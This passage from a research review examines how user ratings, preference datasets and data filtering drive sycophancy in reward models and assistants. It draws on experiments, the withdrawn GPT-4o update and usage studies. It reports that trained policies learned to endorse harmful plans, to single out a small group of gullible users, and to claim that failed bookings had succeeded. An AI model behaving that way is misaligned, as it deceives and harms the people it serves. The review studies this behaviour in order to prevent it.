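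A preference of 59% to 41% puts the endorsement 0.36 points ahead. If a policy starts out giving warm endorsements and warm corrections equally often, training with β = 0.1 would raise the endorsements' share to 97%.

Warmth doesn't seem to explain the participants' preference. One experiment presented both kinds of reply in a neutral, machine-like style and in a casual, warm style, like a message from a close friend. The style had no significant effect on the quality ratings. The experiment comes close to comparing a warm endorsement with a warm correction, but a friendly tone is not the same as acknowledging that someone is hurt. A correction that acknowledged the hurt might have received better ratings.

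The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, in part because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, the model expressed disapproval regardless of what the participant had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so they were right to give its reply a low rating. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, provided the Reddit readers judged them correctly.

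Asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction would probably not remove the bias. Participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the endorsing assistant as for the disapproving one.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar pattern in existing preference datasets. It found 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 of them in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and hedged language than the rejected ones. They were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing, which is the closest of these measures to accepting the user's unfounded belief that the friend has betrayed them.

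The datasets may have contained too few suitable pairs to show a preference about framing. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, found that language models accepted the user's framing in 88% of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 60% for people. If two replies to the same message each have an independent 88% chance of accepting it, only 21% of pairs will contain one reply that accepts it and one that does not, and only those pairs can show which kind people prefer.

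### What a dataset can measure

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for auditing preference data that makes this limit visible. In their terms, a dataset's measurable preferences are the ways its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict people's choices. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for ratings.

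The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to express each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model is given five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. The team keeps a description only if it correlates with the feature's values on new pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

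Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different things. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses come from one model that was prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in substance.

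People's choices also differed between datasets, and were sometimes opposite. In Community Alignment, responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12% more often. Reddit voters favored responses that took a critical stance and emphasized negative consequences, which Community Alignment's annotators disfavored. But Reddit voters also favored anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, by 10%.

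PRISM's annotators preferred responses that engaged with a topic without taking sides. Responses that asserted definitive opinions won 8% less often, and responses that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14% less often. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request reduced the win rate by 31%, and the team used this finding to choose which labels to flip. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences about the same behavior.

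The audit cannot show whether a preference was justified, because its features describe the responses but not the prompts. Leaving out criticism may be fine in an answer about a weekend trip but harmful in one about ending a friendship. This may explain why Community Alignment's annotators favor optimism in this audit but show almost no preference for inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis.

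Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt did not help predict people's choices. They suggest that the responses already imply most of what matters in the prompt. LeVine and colleagues' reward model also scored summaries largely without using the prompts, so a preference that a reward model learns from one kind of conversation could easily affect how it scores another.

In the audit, Community Alignment responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34% less often, apparently because sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn this penalty and apply it to questions where sustainability matters.

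### Whether people judge replies to their own messages worse

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may like the response that seems more supportive, whatever their own beliefs, or may share the user's mistake and pick the response that agrees with it. If shared mistakes are an important cause, prompt writers should be more biased judges of the replies than independent raters. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings by prompt writers produce more sycophantic reward models, but they did not test this.

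Some of the existing data support the conjecture. Reddit votes come mostly from people other than the one who asked, and those voters favored a critical stance. Chatbot Arena visitors, by contrast, judge answers to their own messages. When those messages contained invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

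Community Alignment is also the main evidence against the conjecture, because its annotators started the conversations they rated. The important difference may be the rater's personal stake. A paid annotator who raises a topic for a study has less reason to resent a correction than someone who has just fallen out with a friend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. The datasets also differ in countries, topics and models, so comparing them can't settle the question. A better test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses.

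Chatbot Arena is probably the closest comparison for a developer who uses ratings from a deployed assistant, because its users rate answers to their own messages and are not paid. But many of them come to test models rather than to get help, so the bias could be stronger among people with a real problem.

Ratings also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement. For unverifiable claims, the preferred Chatbot Arena response was more agreeable by a margin of 17.2 points when the user seemed closed and 5.3 points when the user seemed open. When open users made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Some ratings would therefore teach a reward model to favor responses that correct people, even in the dataset with the strongest bias on moral and personal claims.

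In Chatbot Arena, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 points when the stakes were high, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A rule for deleting or reweighting conversations could therefore work on one source of ratings and be wrong for another.

### When a measure counts warmth as sycophancy

Estimates of how much ratings reward sycophancy depend on how researchers define it. The *ELEPHANT* benchmark defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image they want to maintain. On 3,027 requests for advice, language models offered emotional validation in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for human replies, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such behavior can be appropriate in some contexts.

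One of their examples from 2025 resembles the silent friend case. Someone asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. The human reply suggests remembering all the times the asker couldn't answer immediately. GPT-4o's reply says that the anxiety is understandable and that the person is not alone. They call GPT-4o's reply sycophantic because it validates the feeling, although the quoted part does not endorse any false belief. The human reply is more useful because it offers another explanation for the silence, but a good answer could both validate the feeling and offer that explanation.

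*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that tries to measure sycophancy without penalizing empathy, tested this weakness. It used a language model to write replies that would score as low as possible on *ELEPHANT*'s measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. These cold replies passed both those measures and *FIGS*'s own test for sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings to an appropriate degree. A developer who deleted every rating that favored a reply *ELEPHANT* counts as sycophantic could therefore train a reward model to prefer blunt corrections to warm ones.

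Another part of *ELEPHANT* avoids the problem by asking only for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which readers had decided that the poster was not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view. In 48% of cases, language models told both people that they were not at fault. A developer could test a reward model the same way, by scoring replies to the user who feels betrayed and then to the friend, who might describe being accused over a party and a late answer. If the warm endorsement scores above the warm correction for both, the reward model favors agreement with whoever is speaking.

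## Experiments that train assistants on filtered feedback

Filtering user feedback can make an assistant less sycophantic, but in the most direct test so far it did not stop the assistant from learning to endorse harmful ideas. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users and compared several ways of removing the worst conversations. Their filters targeted harmful replies, not emotional or political topics. Experiments from 2026 are more relevant to topic filters because they showed sycophancy spreading from the subjects in the training data to other subjects.

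### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues built four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as anger, gambling or isolation and wanted its support for something harmful. In another, they asked political questions that revealed their views. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they requested a booking through a tool that always failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so no training run had to use the same one twice.

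A second language model played the user and rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The team trained the policy on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method similar to DPO that works with single responses instead of pairs. They then collected conversations with the updated policy and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

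The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already tended to agree with users about politics but gave few harmful replies elsewhere. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging therapy users to pursue plans that would hurt them. It also came to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

The experiment can't show how often real feedback would have this effect, because the team designed the therapy users to reward support for harmful wishes. Real ratings probably have a similar but weaker effect. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people rated endorsing replies about a third of a standard deviation higher than disapproving ones. If a policy gave both kinds equally often and the ratings were normally distributed, about 66% of the best-rated sixteenth of replies would be endorsing.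 Training on those replies as positive examples would favor endorsement, but about a third of them would still be disapproving.

### When only a few users reward endorsement

Many users of a therapy chatbot would presumably rate sound advice highly, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups, one that rewarded support for harmful wishes and one that rewarded good advice. The policy could read background notes that described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and users in the second as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the policy learned to endorse their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It treated the first group almost as badly as it did when that group was much larger.

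The policy could also learn from less obvious cues. In follow-up tests with two groups of equal size, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the policy learned that people who liked red rewarded endorsement. In another test, the opening messages did not differ between the groups, so the policy had to tell the groups apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with the first group and 20% of conversations with the second.

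A post about the experiments suggests that the number of such users matters more than their share of the data. If so, a topic filter would have to catch almost every conversation on the topic. Suppose 10% of a million rated conversations are emotional and a classifier finds 95% of them. The 5,000 it misses would make up about 0.6% of the remaining data. That is less than the 2% in the experiment, but might still be enough for a model to learn how users rate replies when they are upset. A reward model that reads the whole conversation could learn this as well as a policy could.

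Harm that affects so few users is hard to find with ordinary tests. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues report scores on a sycophancy benchmark of quiz questions, some with a hint about what the user believes. Higher scores mean more sycophancy. The policy scored 0.14 before training, 0.21 after training on therapy users who all rewarded endorsement, and 0.13 when only 2% of them did.

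### Removing the harmful conversations

The team used GPT-4o-mini to filter the conversations before each round of training. In one version, it followed a general instruction to identify harmful behavior by the assistant. In another, it applied a written set of principles. In a third, it rated harm on a five-point scale, and the team removed every conversation that scored above 2, roughly the untrained policy's level in the therapy setting. The last version used the general instruction but turned the flagged conversations into negative examples instead of deleting them, which is close to relabeling.

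Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best across the four settings. The separate benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. Filtering also sometimes led the policy to steer users more subtly.

Williams and colleagues had expected better results, and they found two reasons for the failures. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the harmful behavior. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful behavior, and the conversations that passed were much milder than the policy's average output, but the policy still became harmful. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation.

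According to the post, the policy extrapolated from the mild conversations, where slightly more harmful replies still got better ratings. The linear reward model from the theory section shows how this could happen. Suppose each reply to the user with the silent friend has a level of agreement, from 0 for the warm correction to 1 for the warm endorsement, and a filter removes every reply above 0.4. If 60% of users prefer a reply at 0.4 to one at 0.2, the best-fitting reward rises by 0.41 points over that interval. It would then rise by about 2 points over the whole scale, as if 88% of users preferred the full endorsement to the correction, although the training data contain no full endorsements.

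Real models are not linear, and these numbers are invented. But the example suggests that a developer who removes only the worst replies should also check which kinds of reply the ratings favor among those that remain. A topic filter has an advantage because it also removes the mild emotional conversations, so the model has no ratings on that topic to extrapolate from. Feedback on other subjects could still show the same preference, for instance if users prefer slightly generous comments on their essays.

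The filter was more useful for checking finished answers than for cleaning training data. It could identify most of the harmful therapy and political replies that the trained policy wrote, so a developer could have used it to block them. The rising share of conversations the filter rejected would also have been a warning sign during training.

KTO trains the policy directly on the ratings, so none of these experiments tests a separate reward model. A reward model could extrapolate in the same way and give its highest scores to replies more extreme than any in its data. The closest comparison involving real users is Han and colleagues' filtering of their Love model's data, which helped only marginally. Neither team removed a whole topic from its data.

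### Adding safety data

A developer could dilute conversations with better examples instead of removing them. Williams and colleagues mixed two public datasets of human judgments, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into each round of training. Harmful behavior fell only slightly in some settings, even when these datasets supplied up to 75% of the training data.

The added data improved the policy's benchmark results. After training on therapy ratings mixed with HH-RLHF, the policy scored 0.06 on the quiz questions, less than half its score before any training. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have concluded that the policy had become less sycophantic, even though it was still encouraging therapy users to harm themselves or others.

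This probably happened because the two sources of data did not conflict much. The policy could match the safety data on most requests and still satisfy the simulated users in therapy conversations. Counseling pairs were much more effective in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but they covered the same topic as the test. Similarly, a developer who removes emotional conversations and adds honest answers about science might make the model more honest about science but improve little else.

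### From one subject to another

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behavior also carried over easily to kinds of problems that the team had left out of training within the same setting, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, a policy trained only to give advice on risky choices began telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this kind of spread for sycophancy itself. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They then measured how often the models gave sycophantic answers in the area they had trained on and in others, including finance, security and sports. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

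Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the share of sycophantic answers in the trained area, p_new is the share in a new area, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β describe how well the behavior spreads between the two areas. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so the two rates were nearly the same. A model that was sycophantic in 60% of its legal answers would be sycophantic in about 60% of its sports answers.

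When the team fitted this relationship to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation in the new area. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved both rates together, so reducing the spread usually meant teaching less sycophancy.

Unsafe advice spread less readily than sycophancy. The team could limit its spread further by training only the last few layers of the model, but this did not contain sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, so models behave in new areas as if those areas had been part of the training data.

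Their results are a serious problem for topic filters, but the experiment was an extreme case. Every training answer was sycophantic, and the models learned by imitation, without ratings or a reward model. All of the areas involved advice, and none was specifically about emotional support. In ordinary feedback, some users reward agreement and others reward correction, so models should learn sycophancy less strongly. Törnberg and colleagues' experiment was closer to a real topic filter because it used simulated ratings and removed one political domain. Most of the partisan difference remained in that experiment too, in the smallest model.

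This broad spread differs from the finding that a policy can confine harmful behavior to 2% of users, probably because of what the training data penalized. Williams and colleagues' policy received many ratings from users who disliked harmful endorsements, so training pushed it to learn when to avoid them. Mukherjee and colleagues' models had no examples of honest advice in any area. A developer who deletes every emotional conversation also deletes the ratings from upset users who preferred a correction. If the remaining data reward agreement, the model could not learn from them that emotional conversations are different.

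Good habits can spread to new topics in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on truthful answers made models more accurate on new kinds of questions. A topic filter is therefore safer if the remaining feedback rewards the assistant for telling people when they are wrong about recipes, code or train times. A developer can check this before deleting anything.

### Sycophancy from seemingly neutral data

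Checking the remaining data for agreement may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the training of OLMo 3, an open language model with published training data. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user object to each answer. The model switched to a wrong answer in about 12% of cases before preference training and in 32% after training with DPO.

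The preference data contained no clear examples of this behavior. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples had more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrected a fact, neither response gave in to a false objection. The data did not favor agreement in general either. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy came from the pair of models that had written many of the responses. In about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on the difference between their responses made OLMo more like the large model, including in its tendency to give in. Training on that half of the data alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred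 and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the models became. Six related training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while imitating the preferred responses produced less than half the increase.

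They also tried to reduce sycophancy by using the model's internal activations to find the examples that seemed to push it most toward giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of these examples did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63% after removing just 30,000. As few as 75,000 randomly chosen examples from the Qwen half produced the full effect, so the cause was spread across the data rather than concentrated in a few conversations.

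A topic filter would probably not remove this source of sycophancy, because the remaining responses would still come from the same two writers. The problem should be smaller when users rate responses all from one assistant, since there is no consistent difference between writers. Blank and colleagues' measure covers only factual questions, and they did not train a separate reward model. Their most practical suggestion is to take preferred and rejected responses from similarly sycophantic models, for example by having a judge choose among responses from many models.

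Training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the prompt included a user's belief. Removing emotional conversations would therefore not be enough to prevent these errors if the ratings of casual chat still rewarded warmth over accuracy.

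### An analogy with filtering pretraining text

Developers have much more experience filtering pretraining text than filtering feedback, and they often filter it to remove toxic language. The analogy is loose, but both kinds of filtering remove examples of something a model will meet later. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out toxic text led models to generate less of it, as intended, but also made them worse at identifying it.

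The second effect matters more for a reward model, which judges responses rather than writing them. A reward model trained without examples of people rejecting flattering replies may be worse at recognizing flattery. The loss should be smaller than when pretraining data is filtered, though, because filtering feedback doesn't remove what the base model has already learned about friendships, grief and politics from ordinary text.

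*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that including some toxic text in pretraining can make a model's toxicity easier to reduce later. The experiments added varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan to a clean pretraining dataset. Base models trained on a larger share of 4chan text were more toxic, but up to a point they were also less toxic after researchers steered them away from toxicity. Measurements of the models' internal activations suggested that they had developed a clearer representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. The equivalent for feedback data would be to keep some flattering replies, labeled as worse.

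Filters can also remove more than developers intend. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes two studies in which toxicity filtering also marginalized dialects and mentions of minority identities. A classifier for emotional or political conversations could make similar mistakes, such as treating a practical question about a same-sex marriage as political. The reward model would then have less data on what the users who ask such questions consider a good answer, even when their questions were neither emotional nor controversial.

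## What deployed assistants show

Most of the experiments on filtered feedback used simulated users or narrow training sets. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 used ratings from real ChatGPT users, and OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The case is harder to interpret than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI reports in its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that besides flattering users, the model reinforced their doubts and anger and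 encouraged impulsive decisions. The user with the silent friend might have received a reply that confirmed the betrayal and suggested ending the friendship that evening.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which lets the assistant draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because it sometimes favors agreeable responses. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback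 and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

An invented calculation shows when a new signal of this kind matters most. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main signal and a user signal. The user signal puts a warm endorsement 0.36 points ahead of a warm correction, the figure derived earlier from Cheng and colleagues' live conversations. If the main signal puts the correction g points ahead, the endorsement gets the higher total when

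0.36 · w > g · (1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the user signal. With w = 0.1, the endorsement wins only if g is below 0.04, and with w = 0.3, only if g is below 0.15. The user signal therefore changes the outcome only where the main signal scores the endorsement and the correction almost equally. A main reward model trained without emotional conversations might well score the two almost equally in such conversations. Filtering its data could then make the policy more sycophantic if the developer kept those conversations in the user signal.

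Filtering the user signal's data instead would not fully remove the signal's influence, because the model that produces it would still score emotional conversations. A developer could remove that influence by setting w to zero for emotional prompts, so that only the main signal applies to them.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The A/B tests measured thumbs up and down, choices between two responses, and usage, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on them.

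None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a release over behavior problems, even if the A/B tests look good.

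OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A topic filter could cause a similar oversight. If a developer removes emotional conversations from a dataset and draws both the training prompts and the test prompts from what is left, neither the reward model's training nor its tests will cover those conversations.

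The case is good evidence that a careful release process can miss sycophancy, because OpenAI describes directly how that happened. It is weaker evidence that user ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new signal. The case also provides little evidence about topic filters, since nothing indicates that OpenAI had removed any kind of conversation from the data. At most, it gives developers a reason to distrust unfiltered ratings and to test for sycophancy whatever data they use.

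### How often people bring personal matters to an assistant

Personal conversations are a small share of use in the companies' own data, but the exact share depends on the definition. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic ran an automated classifier on about 4.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. The classifier labeled 2.9% of them affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need led the user to seek something like counseling, relationship advice, or company. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5% of all conversations.

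The figures for ChatGPT are similar. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games and role play. By a broader measure, about 11% of messages expressed views or feelings without asking for information or action. Some of those would be belief-laden messages that a count of emotional topics would miss.

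Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Guidance includes many questions about careers, health and money that Anthropic would not have counted as affective in 2025, so this figure doesn't mean that personal use had doubled in a year.

The ChatGPT figure may be too low, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. People with something painful or embarrassing to discuss seem more likely to delete their conversations or opt out. The researchers also excluded users who gave their age as under 18. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), young people use chatbots for homework and also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious.

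Surveys give much higher numbers because they count people instead of conversations. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion and 68% said they had asked it for advice (Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a companion reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI makes them lonelier. "Advice" could also include practical questions, such as which phone to buy. The Pew Research Center asked a narrower question and found that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI as a secret confidant*.

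The surveys and the usage data are compatible. If every user had 50 conversations a month, one of them personal, only 2% of conversations would be personal, even though every user would have had one.

### Why a small share is still many people

ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% of messages comes to about 50 million a day. Much rarer kinds of conversation are also numerous. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment in a given week. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, compares one of these estimates with OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users. The last column of the table extends her comparison to all three estimates.

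| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap. In the last row, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warns that these rare events are hard to measure, because a detector that finds most of the real cases will also flag some people who are not at risk. The numbers are rough, but even if half of the users were flagged by mistake, each row would still include hundreds of thousands of people.

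In the first two rows, the share of users is five to seven times the share of messages. A developer who counts only messages would therefore underestimate how many people a blind spot affects.

Emotional conversations may also be concentrated among people who are already struggling. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a monthlong study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Their difficulties may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. If these users also rate more responses than other people do, their preferences would strongly influence any reward model trained on emotional conversations.

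Some of these users may have nobody else to correct a bad answer. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, a professional or a website. Others told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

These conversations are harder to separate from the rest than one might expect from the percentages. Anthropic found in 2025 that long coaching or counseling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, even though the user had come for something else. Human checkers also had trouble placing conversations in a single category. A filter that checks only the first message would keep a conversation that starts with a cover letter and ends with the user talking about being lonely, along with any ratings the user gave near the end.

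### Conversations excluded for privacy

Health made up 27% of the requests for guidance in Anthropic's 2026 study, more than any other category, but some companies have promised not to train on conversations in their health products. Microsoft says it does not train AI models on conversations in Copilot Health, which it launched in March 2026 (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions*). Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises when they launched health products in January 2026, according to the AI Institute for Gastroenterology.

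In the United States, such promises depend largely on the companies. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the country has no general privacy law, and that its health privacy law covers only certain organizations, such as hospitals and insurers. Each company can therefore set its own rules for health data and change them later, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its promise about training.

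Excluding conversations for privacy leaves the same gap in the reward model's training data as a topic filter. It also removes ratings that favor honest answers, such as a frightened user's thumbs up for a reply that kindly explains why a headache is unlikely to be a tumor. If the privacy promise covers all training, developers can't use these users' messages to train the policy either.

The gap probably covers only some health conversations. Users ask for guidance on health and wellness in about 1.6% of conversations with Claude, an estimate calculated from Anthropic's figures, but many people ask such questions in an ordinary chat, where the stricter rule may not apply. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said ChatGPT would suggest moving health conversations into the protected section. Under the original promise, every user who accepted would have removed a conversation from the potential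 training data. These users are probably not typical, since people with a long illness have more reason to connect their medical records. The health conversations left in the data could then come mostly from people with minor complaints.

Future rules could cover much more than health. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive chats, with no training, no advertising and little human review. It would protect users well, but if many chose it, developers would lose most of their feedback on grief, family conflict and faith. Existing opt-out settings have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

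Privacy rules apply to users' own conversations, but a developer can still pay people to write and judge invented conversations about illness or distress. OpenAI similarly asked clinicians to write ideal responses to prompts about mental health. A developer who deletes emotional conversations to prevent sycophancy could replace them in the same way.

### Sycophancy in released models

Anthropic's 2026 study also measured how often Claude was sycophantic with people who wanted guidance. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when the user objected, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. One example of sycophancy Anthropic gives is agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side, which is much like warmly endorsing the user who feels betrayed by a friend.

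The grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. These rates are for the models in use in March and April 2026, and Anthropic has released newer ones since.

Anthropic suggests that pressure from users is part of the reason. People objected to what Claude said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with such objections and 9% of those without. But more frequent objections can't explain much of the difference between topics. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every topic, 10.9% of relationship conversations would be sycophantic, compared with 10.4% of the others. Most of the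 gap must come from something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of a story, or from objections having a stronger effect in relationship conversations.

The two areas with the highest rates closely match emotionally sensitive and belief-laden conversations. This pattern is consistent with biased ratings causing sycophancy, since people may reward agreement most when they are hurt or devout. It is also consistent with gaps in the data causing sycophancy, since a reward model trained on few relevant judgments might score a sympathetic endorsement as highly as a sympathetic correction. Or these questions may be harder, because an assistant can't check what a friend intended or whether a prayer was answered. Usage data alone can't separate these explanations.

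Anthropic responded by adding training data on the topic. It identified how users put pressure on Claude, for example by criticizing its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. It then built artificial relationship conversations around these patterns. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. This trained the model on sensitive conversations without relying on upset users to judge the answers.

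In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7, one of the first models trained with this data, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new data covered only relationships. Anthropic cautions that many things change between two models and that it had no comparison version trained without the new data, so the result doesn't establish that training on relationship conversations reduced sycophancy on other topics.

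The stress test used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model read the start of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. The test is deliberately difficult, so its rates aren't comparable with the 9% and 25% from ordinary use. The choice of conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, they would overrepresent that model's weaknesses, and a new model with different weaknesses would look better than it would on a random sample.

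OpenAI's published results are harder to apply to a quarrel between friends. *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. After later work with clinicians, OpenAI reported further reductions of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standards on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Those standards include not affirming unfounded beliefs, but they also cover things like directing people to a crisis line, so a model could improve a great deal on them and still agree too readily with a user who says a friend has betrayed them by not answering for two days.

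## Correcting labels instead of deleting conversations

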